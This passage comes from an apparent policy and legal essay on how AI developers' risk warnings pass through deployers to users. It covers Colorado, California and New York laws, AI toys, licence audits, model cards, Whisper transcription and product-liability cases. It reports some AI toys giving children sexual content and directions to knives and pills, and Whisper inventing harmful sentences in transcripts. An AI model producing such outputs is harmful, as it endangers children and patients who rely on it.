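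Colorado's original AI law never took effect. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, weeks before the law was due to start on 30 June, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Colorado Hits Reset*). The replacement applies from 1 January 2027. A court challenge by xAI could have delayed it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A view from DC*) still gave 1 January as the start date.

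The new law keeps the two-step flow of information but drops many of the duties to act on the risks. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the dropped provisions include the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Documents and notices therefore matter more under the new law than under the old one.

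The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's access to, or terms for, jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. It requires developers to tell deployers about significant updates and "known limitations", including known risks and circumstances in which they should not use the tool. For example, if a company sells employers a tool that scores job applicants, and knows that it unfairly marks people down for career gaps, it must tell the employers.

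The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and how to find out more. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the tool played and how the applicant can learn the tool's name, version and developer. The statute does not require it to mention career gaps at any stage. An applicant who asks for the tool's name could then look for the developer's public documents, an option that Anthropic's terms don't guarantee. But the developer has to give its list of limitations only to deployers.

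The warning can still reach someone who can act on it. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review, which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have access to information about the tool's material limitations and must not simply adopt its score. A reviewer who knows about the career-gap problem can correct the decision even if the applicant never learns of the problem. But the applicant has to ask for the review, and many may not if they don't know that something specific went wrong.

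The statute excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for these decisions and the usage policy forbids such use. If an employer ignores the policy and ranks applicants with a general chatbot, the exclusion arguably no longer applies, and the employer would have to notify applicants. But a developer that neither sold nor marketed the chatbot for that purpose owes the employer no documentation, even though such an employer could be the deployer that most needs a warning.

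Most of the law does not apply to medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. Except in employment, most of it also does not apply to health care providers and insurers covered by the federal health-privacy law, but they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They may combine this notice with others about patients' rights. The medicines app probably falls outside the law anyway, because answering a question about a dose doesn't decide whether anyone gets care.

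The statute also voids indemnity clauses that would make a deployer pay for the developer's own wrongdoing in a discrimination case, or make the developer pay for the deployer's. It makes an exception for a developer if the deployer used its tool in an unintended way and the developer supplied the required documentation. This gives developers a financial reason to put their warnings in writing for deployers, but no similar reason to make sure that consumers see them.

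Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies will usually have sixty days to correct a violation first. Businesses and consumer advocates still disagree about the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer advocates asked for stronger rules.

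California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day and require a fuller notice. Zweifel-Keegan explains that before using a tool, a business must describe which personal information affects the output, what a human contributes and how people can opt out. With some exceptions, it must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The notice describes how the tool works, and the business still does not have to disclose how it is known to fail, but readers can act on what they learn. The regulations cover fewer tools than Colorado's law because they apply only where a tool substantially replaces human judgement.

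### Publishing to everyone

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, often called frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

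Under these laws, developers publish the document on their own websites, so deployers cannot withhold it. But the laws do not require anyone to show it to a product's users. To find it, a patient would first have to learn which model the app runs on, as with system cards.

California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that misstates doses could injure more than 50 people over a year, one at a time, without meeting that definition. A developer may still describe dosing errors in its system card, but the catastrophic-risk rules do not require it to.

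### Prescribing the message on the screen

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, require operators to notify users directly. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. It also requires operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Operators must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to a risk warning, though it doesn't name the harm.

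These laws make it hard for operators to hide the message, and a regulator can check compliance by opening the app. California also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas Colorado's automated-decision law gives consumers no new right to sue. But legislators had to choose one message to suit every companion chatbot. They could not have known that a particular model tends to agree with users' delusions, or that the next version would stop doing so. The medicines app would normally fall outside both laws.

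China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, add a check by the next company in the chain. A service that generates content must put a visible label on it and a hidden one in the file's data. When someone uploads the file to a social platform, the platform must look for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. App stores must also ask whether an app generates content and check how it labels that content.

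A fake video of a doctor recommending a dose could therefore keep its label well beyond the service that made it. But the service may give a copy without a visible label to a user who asks for one, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps a record. In that case, a click-through agreement replaces the technical safeguard. Like OpenAI's voice disclosures, the label also doesn't help viewers judge whether the dose is right.

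### Comparing the designs

| | Inform the next company | Inform the public | Prescribe the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main examples | EU Articles 13 and 53, Colorado | California's SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | EU Article 50, companion-chatbot laws, China's labels |
| Can it convey a specific weakness? | Yes | Yes, but the focus is on catastrophic risk | Rarely |
| How would a user learn of the weakness? | The deployer chooses to mention it | The user identifies the model and finds the report | Usually from another source |
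| Who else can act on the information? | The deployer, by changing the product | Researchers, journalists and deployers | Few people, since it adds little they don't know |
| How can a regulator check compliance? | By requesting the documents | By visiting the developer's website | By opening the product |

An advantage of informing deployers is that they can fix problems as well as describe them, for instance by blocking questions about dosing. But outside its high-risk rules, the AI Act does not require deployers to act on what developers tell them, so whether they do depends on other incentives, such as the fear of being sued.

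Users are far more likely to see a message that the law prescribes, but it may be of little use to them. In the invented figures used earlier, a specific warning that deployers could choose to pass on protected about 1.3% of users. Suppose a law puts an AI notice in front of everyone, and that 0.2 of users still read it and 0.7 of those readers still understand it. Because the notice doesn't mention doses, suppose that only 0.1 of those who understand it check the label, instead of 0.3. The notice then protects 1.4% of users. Replacing the specific warning with this vaguer one gains almost nothing, because the smaller share who check the label offsets nearly all of the wider reach.

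Lawmakers could combine the designs by requiring deployers to show users the documented weaknesses that matter for the product's ordinary use. Colorado already requires developers to document known limitations, so this would be a small addition. Meta's "known dangers" rule for its Llama models is a similar requirement set by a company rather than by law.

There are good objections to this. A full list of weaknesses would be long, and users would soon ignore it. Developers might also describe problems more vaguely if they expected customers and opposing lawyers to read every word, leaving deployers less informed than they are now. A narrower duty, limited to errors that could cause physical injury or serious financial loss, would keep the list short. But someone would have to decide which errors qualify, and the deployer, who knows the product best, also has the most to lose by deciding honestly.

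## How much survives the deployer

No published study appears to measure how often a warning in a developer's document reaches users' screens. Researchers would have to find out what the developer told each deployer, which is usually private, and then check what hundreds of products display. They have instead measured things that are easier to observe, such as whether programmers keep the licence attached to a model they reuse, or whether employers post a notice that their city requires. These are proxies for the first two factors in the earlier calculation, the chance that a deployer passes a warning on and the chance that users can then see it. Most of the measured rates are very low, but each proxy leaves something out, so the true rates for risk warnings could be quite different.

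### Adult chatbots in children's toys

According to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office to the Federal Trade Commission (2026), OpenAI answers the question "Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?" by saying that ChatGPT is not for children under 13, that it may produce inappropriate output, and that parents and teachers should be careful about exposing children to it. This is a reasonable risk warning because it includes both a hazard and an instruction. But a parent buying a talking teddy bear has no reason to look up OpenAI's advice on ChatGPT, and may not know that the bear has anything to do with OpenAI.

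In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, reported on its tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. Owners could choose the bear's AI model on a web portal. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual conversations took place on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, while the advice about knives and matches came from a model by the French company Mistral. A warning about one model would therefore have stopped applying to the bear once its owner switched to another.

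*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (OPB, 2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed suspending FoloToy. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a safety audit of all its products, then resumed sales after about a week of what it called rigorous review. By then the portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month, and neither company would tell Landymore whether the suspension had been lifted. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy still had no access, though the company was still advertising GPT-5.1. The bear was therefore back on sale, but perhaps without OpenAI's permission. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not use, opened an account under another name, or switched to one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

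PIRG next examined how developers screen their customers. Its report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, which PIRG president Park (2026) credits to R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, came out on 2 March 2026. According to da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers applied for access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The other four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the five platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

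According to Da Costa, PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, which Google bans from products for minors. These counts depend partly on what sellers say about their toys, and the FoloToy episode shows that such claims are hard to verify.

The sign-up test measured only the first check a developer could make. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that look for harmful content, on traffic from its API, so it might have noticed the imitation bear if children had started using it. A toy maker could get past Anthropic's question by lying. But the question gives Anthropic a record of who said they were building for children, and gives an honest toy maker an early sign that special rules apply. By not asking, the other developers save their customers a few seconds but lose both benefits.

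OpenAI's and Google's warnings fail to reach parents for different reasons. OpenAI allows its models to be used in toys, so a toy maker that doesn't pass on the warning about age 13 may still be complying with its contract. Google doesn't allow this use, so a toy maker that uses Gemini has broken its contract, and Google has either failed to notice or not acted. Requiring deployers to repeat the warning would address only OpenAI's case, because a company that ignores Google's ban is unlikely to tell customers about it.

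OpenAI could reasonably reply that its warning about ChatGPT need not apply to a toy. A toy maker can restrict the topics, filter the answers and test the result with children in mind, so a well-built toy might suit a six-year-old even if ChatGPT does not. OpenAI has said that toy makers are responsible for keeping minors safe. PIRG's later tests give this argument some support. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was among the better performers of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, and it ended inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy seems to have made the bear safer by changing the product, without help from a warning to parents.

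Other toy makers did worse. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had announced a detailed review after the first. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tried the toy for five minutes would not discover the problem. In separate tests of three toys, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children, even though all three toys had some safeguards. Many toy makers' safeguards are not yet good enough to replace the warning.

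Parents get little information about the AI toys they buy. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, complained that toy makers and AI companies do not tell buyers enough about which models the toys use, how the companies tested them or what protections they added. In November 2026 a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. The higher age may have had little to do with AI. US law requires laboratory testing of products designed mainly for children of 12 or under, and a seller might choose a teenage setting to avoid that testing. Either way, a parent who noticed the setting would have had to work out the reason for it.

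Some parents received false reassurance instead of a warning. PIRG found that the Ropet robotic pet took photographs in "Minor Mode", which its maker claims prevents new photographs. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe, and to warn families who already own one. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a post on the small toy blog toynews-online.biz, reports that California will pause sales of such toys from 1 January. A ban on sales doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning, though it would also keep well-made toys off the shelves.

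### What happens to licences when programmers reuse models

Toys are a small and unusually alarming sample. To get a larger one, researchers have studied free models, because the models and much of the software that uses them are public. Developers share models and datasets on the website Hugging Face, and programmers publish their code on GitHub. Many of the models carry a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use as long as people who redistribute the work keep the licence text and the credits. Others carry a licence written for AI, such as OpenRAIL or Meta's Llama licence, with use restrictions that programmers must pass on. This is a kind of pass-through duty, and anyone can check whether programmers fulfil it.

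Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence records for 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. Because a file can mention a model without using it, they analysed the structure of each file and kept only code that loaded a model. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They used a program to read each project's licence files and a set of compatibility rules to check whether the project's licence was consistent with the model's.

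Of 362,424 steps from a model to an application, 35.5% failed the test. In about 85% of the failures, the model had an AI licence with restrictions and the application had a permissive licence without them. But the result depends heavily on the rules used. Under two older sets of rules, which were not designed for AI licences, the failure rate was 1.1% and 3.2%.

The higher figure assumes that an application must include the model's licence terms even if the programmer's own code has a different licence. Many AI licences require this of people who redistribute a model, but it is less clear whether the requirement applies to every project in the audit. A short program may contain only the model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Its author could argue that the project's MIT licence covers only the program, and that users get the model and its original licence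 from Hugging Face. The 35.5% may therefore include many projects whose authors broke no rule, although their users would still have to go to Hugging Face to learn about the restrictions.

The same research group published two follow-ups. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced whole chains from dataset to model to application and checked whether each type of licence reappeared at the next step. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covered only permissive licences and checked whether people had kept the short notices those licences require.

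| | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* | *Don't Trust the Label* | *Permissive-Washing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 136,000 applications using 6,999 models | 232,270 chains ending in 24,076 applications | 124,278 chains ending in 28,516 applications |
| What had to survive the last step | An AI licence | An AI licence | The model's copyright notice |
| How often it did | 0.4% | 4.2% | 5.75% |
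| Main reason for caution | The application's licence may cover only its own code | The sample includes only models that declare their training data | Few models had a complete notice to pass on |

Survival was ten times higher in the second audit than in the first, but the researchers had changed both the sample and the method, so the difference is not evidence that programmers became more careful. The second audit included StarCoder, a model that writes computer code and has a licence restricting its use. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped the StarCoder licence.

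The copyright notices are probably the best analogue of a warning, because the programmer only has to copy a piece of text, which is free and doesn't put customers off. Programmers were familiar with such notices, since about 74% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own, but they mostly failed to pass on other people's. If deployers passed on risk warnings as rarely as programmers passed on these notices, and the earlier invented figures held for the other steps, a warning would protect about 12 users in 10,000 instead of 126.

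That number is not a reliable estimate, because the people in these audits are often hobbyists or researchers, and many of their projects never become products with end users. A firm with paying customers and a lawyer may behave better. The audits also don't cover businesses that rent a model through an API, whose duties are in a contract rather than in a file distributed with the code.

These licence clauses restrict uses rather than warn about risks. A programmer who deletes a licence file forbidding medical uses may leave users no worse off if the app has nothing to do with medicine, while one who keeps the file may still sell a medical app to people who never see it. The researchers read files and labels but did not look at what the applications displayed. Their audits show how often intermediaries preserve required text when nobody is checking, which is relevant to warnings but does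 not measure how often they reach users.

Meta's terms for its Llama models require businesses to tell end users about known dangers, so users could miss those warnings if the licence is lost. A programmer who takes a Llama-based component from a project labelled only "MIT", and anyone who builds on that programmer's work, may never learn of the duty to warn.

### What there is to pass on

A deployer can warn users about a specific weakness only if it knows about it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the model card may be the only information a deployer gets from the developer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documents attached to the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific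 content, but only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable uses.

The 75.2% figure is a generous measure of warnings because the researchers searched the cards for safety-related keywords, which can appear in sentences that give no useful warning. They found that safety sections often relied on phrases such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model or when it failed. A deployer that showed users such a phrase would tell them little more than "AI can make mistakes" does. The most common topics were information security and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which matter more to governments than to a user asking about a painkiller.

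Documents were fuller for some developers' models than for others, but not noticeably fuller for popular models than for less popular ones. Meta's and Google's cards had many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, had few. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards and licences do not refer to it, so a deployer could follow every document supplied with the model and never learn that the policy exists.

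Larger developers disclose more, but the amount varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they publish on subjects such as training data, risks and the use of their models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the questions had also become harder. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures disclosure to the public, and many of its questions would not interest a patient. A company could lose points for not disclosing its computing power and still warn deployers clearly about doses. The range of scores matters more than the average, because it shows that what a deployer can find out depends greatly on whose model it chose.

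*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about deployers. It covers 30 agents, AI products that carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as booking travel or editing a company's code. Nearly all run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers found no published results from the agent maker's own safety tests for 25 of the 30. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, four came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. All four were products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also built the models those agents run on.

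This suggests that less safety information is available when a product passes to a second company. A developer's system card describes the model, but an agent can also click, buy and delete, and the firm that gave it those abilities ought to test them. But the three developers are far larger than most agent makers and under more scrutiny, so they might publish more regardless of their position in the chain. A firm may also test carefully and not publish the results.

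### A notice that the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is close to a natural test of a compulsory notice. Employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The employer is the deployer here, often of software bought from a specialist firm, and the candidate is the affected person.

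For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices from only 13 (about 3%).

The 97% probably includes employers that did not break the law. Some presumably used no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. The law also lets them notify candidates by post or email, where the students would not have seen the notice. An applicant who finds no notice therefore cannot tell whether the employer is disobeying the law or exempt from it.

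*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, gives some evidence that the low number of official violations came largely from how the city looked for them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, though these were not proven violations. The auditors also called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

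The New York evidence is better than the licence audits in one respect, because it covers what members of the public could find. But it covers an AI notice and a bias audit, not a warning about a tool's other known weaknesses. If the law required a fuller warning, it would be just as hard to find out who had to give it.

### A caution that hospitals' suppliers worked around

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free model that turns speech into text. In the model card, OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk settings, such as decisions where errors could have serious results. The MIT licence did not make following this advice a condition of use.

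*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained wholly invented phrases or sentences, in a test on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or made false claims about someone. Someone testing Whisper on only twenty recordings could easily see no inventions at all.

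Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that, by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla had trained the model further on medical language and said it knew about the invented text and was working on the problem. Either the warning had reached Nabla, or Nabla had discovered the problem itself.

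Nabla could argue that its use was not the kind OpenAI had advised against, because a doctor was supposed to read and correct the software's draft note before anyone relied on it. That arrangement would be sensible if doctors could check the draft against the original recording, but Nabla's tool deleted the recording, for what the company called data safety reasons. A doctor who doubted a sentence had only memory to check it against, so a warning that transcripts may contain invented text would have been true but much less useful than it looked.

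Newer speech models have since replaced the versions involved, so the error rates from 2024 are weak evidence about current products. The case is still useful because the deployer evidently knew of the hazard and hospitals bought the product anyway, which better documentation from OpenAI would not have changed.

### Why warnings get lost

Users can't tell why a warning is missing, but the remedy depends on the reason. Some deployers never received the warning. A toy maker that ticks a box at sign-up may not know that OpenAI advises parents to keep ChatGPT away from young children, and a programmer who downloads a Qwen model isn't pointed to Alibaba's policy. *Don't Trust the Label* found that 62.3% of the chains it examined passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence, which left later users with nothing reliable to consult. Only the people upstream can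 fix this, by attaching a written warning to what they supply.

Other deployers have the text but don't realise that it applies to them. The licence audits offer some evidence of this. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, programmers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence for their own project. Few of them had much to gain from the wrong choice, so they more likely made a mistake than broke the terms deliberately. Copyleft licences, an older type that requires people to share modified software on the same terms, survived the step from model to application in 39% of cases in the 2026 audit, about nine times as often as AI licences. Programmers have worked with copyleft for decades and have software that alerts them to it. Similar tools for AI licences might prevent much of the loss at little cost.

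Tools will not help where the deployer would rather customers didn't know about a risk. A company selling a toy for three-year-olds is unlikely to print on the box that the chatbot's developer considers it unsuitable for anyone under 13. An employer may fear that publishing a bias audit will attract lawsuits. The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial, since firms do not announce that they have suppressed a warning, but the motive would explain why some notices stay missing even where the duty to provide them is well known and easy to fulfil. Making a warning more specific could even make deployers less willing to pass it on, because specific warnings deter more buyers than vague ones.

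In many of these cases, nobody with the power to object was checking. Google bans the use of Gemini in children's toys but evidently did not stop several sellers from advertising toys as containing it. New York's enforcement agency missed most of the potential violations that auditors found at the same companies. Such checks take little work compared with testing a model. PIRG and the New York students did much of their checking with a web browser, and a developer or a regulator could do the same.

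Most of the research records only that something was missing, so it cannot show how much each cause contributes. A regulator could separate some of the causes with an experiment. It could find a few hundred products that lack a required notice and write to a random half of the firms, explaining the duty and supplying the exact words. If many more of these firms added the notice than firms that got no letter, ignorance was a large part of the problem. The regulator could then send a second letter, mentioning a fine, to firms that still refused.

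## Whom the law of product liability expects to warn

A patient who takes a wrong dose on the medicines app's advice probably can't enforce the contract between the app firm and the AI developer. But product-liability law lets injured people sue companies they have no contract with, and it can treat a missing warning as a defect. Since the 1960s, American courts have worked out when a manufacturer may leave the warning to a professional or business further down the chain. They developed these rules for drugs, chemicals and machine parts, so how far the rules protect an AI developer is still mostly unsettled.

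### What an injured user has to show

Product liability in the US is mainly state law, but many courts follow the Restatements, summaries of legal principles published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under these principles, a product can be defective in three ways. It may differ from what the manufacturer intended, as when one bottle in a batch explodes. Its design may be dangerous even when every item is made correctly. Or it may be dangerous because it comes without adequate warnings or instructions. To win a claim of this last kind, the patient would need to show that the company had a duty to warn, that it did not warn adequately, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

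In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California explained that the duty to warn covers every company in the chain of distribution, including suppliers of raw materials, and every risk that they knew about or could have discovered from the available science. A developer whose testers have recorded dosing errors knows about them. Companies don't have to warn about obvious dangers, or warn trained users about dangers that are common knowledge in their trade. A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to tell users "AI can make mistakes", because everyone now knows that, but few patients know that a particular model confuses milligrams with micrograms.

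Juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate, and they can be exacting. *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985) concerned a Massachusetts woman who had a stroke after taking contraceptive pills. The manufacturer's booklet warned of abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal but didn't use the word "stroke". The jury found the warning inadequate, and the state's highest court let that verdict stand. A general notice that an AI can make mistakes, printed under its answer about a drug dose, would be much easier to challenge as inadequate than Ortho's booklet.

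Causation is often the hardest part of the claim. If the patient never read anything on the screen, a better warning would have made no difference, so the company's failure to give one did not cause the injury. Many courts help claimants by presuming they would have followed an adequate warning.

### When a professional stands in between

The best-known exception to the duty to warn users directly comes from medicine. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a patient's eyesight had deteriorated after long use of the drug chloroquine. The federal appeals court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" between manufacturer and patient. It reasoned that a doctor who knew the side effect and its symptoms would have an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it developed slowly. The manufacturer still lost because it had not warned doctors properly.

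Under this rule, a drug company that adequately warns the doctor has normally met its duty to the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, decides whether the patient gets the drug, and has an independent professional duty to the patient. Whether doctors pass these warnings on in practice is a separate question, and drug labelling offers evidence on it.

Courts have made exceptions where the doctor's role is smaller. In *MacDonald*, the Massachusetts court required the manufacturer of the pill to warn women directly. Healthy women often chose the pill themselves and might see the prescribing doctor only once a year, and the manufacturer could easily reach them with a leaflet. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had advertised directly to women. A company that advertises to patients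 has a weak argument that only their doctors need the warning. Most other states have not followed New Jersey, so *Perez* illustrates how a court might reason but is weaker evidence of what American law generally requires.

A small app company is not "learned" in the sense used in *Sterling*. Its three employees may be good programmers who know little about pharmacology. They have never met the patient, and they don't review each answer before it appears. The company knows its own product better than the developer does and could test it on a thousand questions about doses, but this makes it a manufacturer with its own duty to warn, not a substitute for a doctor.

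The developer has a better argument if a pharmacist reads each reply before the patient sees it, as Anthropic requires for dose recommendations. The pharmacist can then apply the developer's warning to the particular patient, as the rule assumes a doctor will. Under OpenAI's terms, it may be enough for a pharmacist to have helped design the app. A pharmacist who did only that can't apply the warning to each patient, so a court would have little reason to treat them as a learned intermediary for individual answers.

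### When the middleman is another business

Manufacturers often sell to businesses that aren't professionals in this sense, and the law is stricter when they rely on those businesses to pass on warnings. Under comment n to section 388 of the Second Restatement, a supplier may warn only the buyer if it can reasonably expect the warning to reach the people it is meant to protect. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the danger, the buyer's reliability and the burden of warning users directly.

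California's highest court formally adopted this approach in *Webb*. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Traces of the crocidolite got into cement pipes because Johns-Manville recycled broken products. William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled the pipes, which carried no warning, between 1969 and 1979. In 2011 his doctors diagnosed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville and 18% on Special Electric. The trial judge then threw out the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it didn't need to warn a company that already knew so much about asbestos.

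The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge. It held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users through a buyer only if it proves two things. It must have warned the buyer adequately, or have known that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Special Electric had not conclusively proved either. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric also did not show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

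In an earlier California case that the court discussed, *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), a manufacturer of ski bindings defended itself successfully. It knew that its bindings might not release properly from certain untreated plastic boots, and it had told a rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach each skier, and the shop was itself legally responsible for warning customers.

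An AI developer would have trouble with the first part of this test if it had given the app firm only a general statement that output may be inaccurate. That resembles telling Johns-Manville that asbestos is harmful. A system card with the model's error rate on doses would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the developer had pointed the firm to it. The developer could also argue that a software business should know about such errors anyway. But a court would look for knowledge of the specific danger, which would be harder to attribute to an app firm with three employees than to Johns-Manville, which had a research department. Two of the seven judges in *Webb* would not have excused a supplier merely because its buyer *should* have known of the danger. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye argued that warning a direct customer is so little trouble that the supplier should have to do it.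 This argument is even stronger for a developer, which can email all its API customers at once.

A court would consider three factors from the Third Restatement to judge whether the developer reasonably relied on the app firm. The first is how serious the risk is. The same developer might reasonably leave the warning to a firm whose app recommends films but not to one whose app recommends drug doses, because a wrong dose can kill. The court said that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may need to ask the buyer about its warning practices.

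Another factor is how likely the buyer is to warn. The developer's best argument is that the app firm, as manufacturer of the finished product, has its own duty to warn, and businesses may generally assume that others will obey the law. But a supplier can't ignore known facts suggesting that the warning won't reach users. The Second Restatement recognises that a manufacturer may hide a danger that would make its product less attractive. PIRG's tests of AI toys gave developers public notice that some deployers do not tell parents about such risks.

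A developer can find out whether a deployer displays a warning by opening the app or by asking for a screenshot at sign-up. Checking thousands of products would be expensive, and a developer that found a missing warning would have to do something about it, which could tempt developers not to look. But courts judge the buyer's reliability by what a reasonable supplier would have known, so deliberate ignorance offers limited protection.

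The requirement of *actual* reliance may also affect how developers write their contracts. OpenAI may have weakened its own defence when it dropped the disclosure clause in October 2025, because it could have cited the clause as evidence that it was counting on deployers to warn users. Without such a clause, a jury may still infer reliance from the companies' dealings, but this is harder if the developer never asked the deployer to tell users anything.

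Finally, the court would ask whether the developer could effectively have warned users itself. This factor usually helps suppliers of raw materials, because a company that sells sulphuric acid by the tanker has no control over the label on a bottle of drain cleaner. But an AI developer's model writes the text that the patient reads, so the developer can train it to add a warning to any answer about doses. In her partial dissent, Cantil-Sakauye pointed out that information technology may allow even suppliers of raw materials to reach users.

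The developer would object that deployers can remove such a warning, and that unwanted warnings could break products that need output in a fixed format. These are good reasons not to put a warning in every reply, but they are less convincing when the developer knows that the customer runs a medicines app.

### When the model is a component

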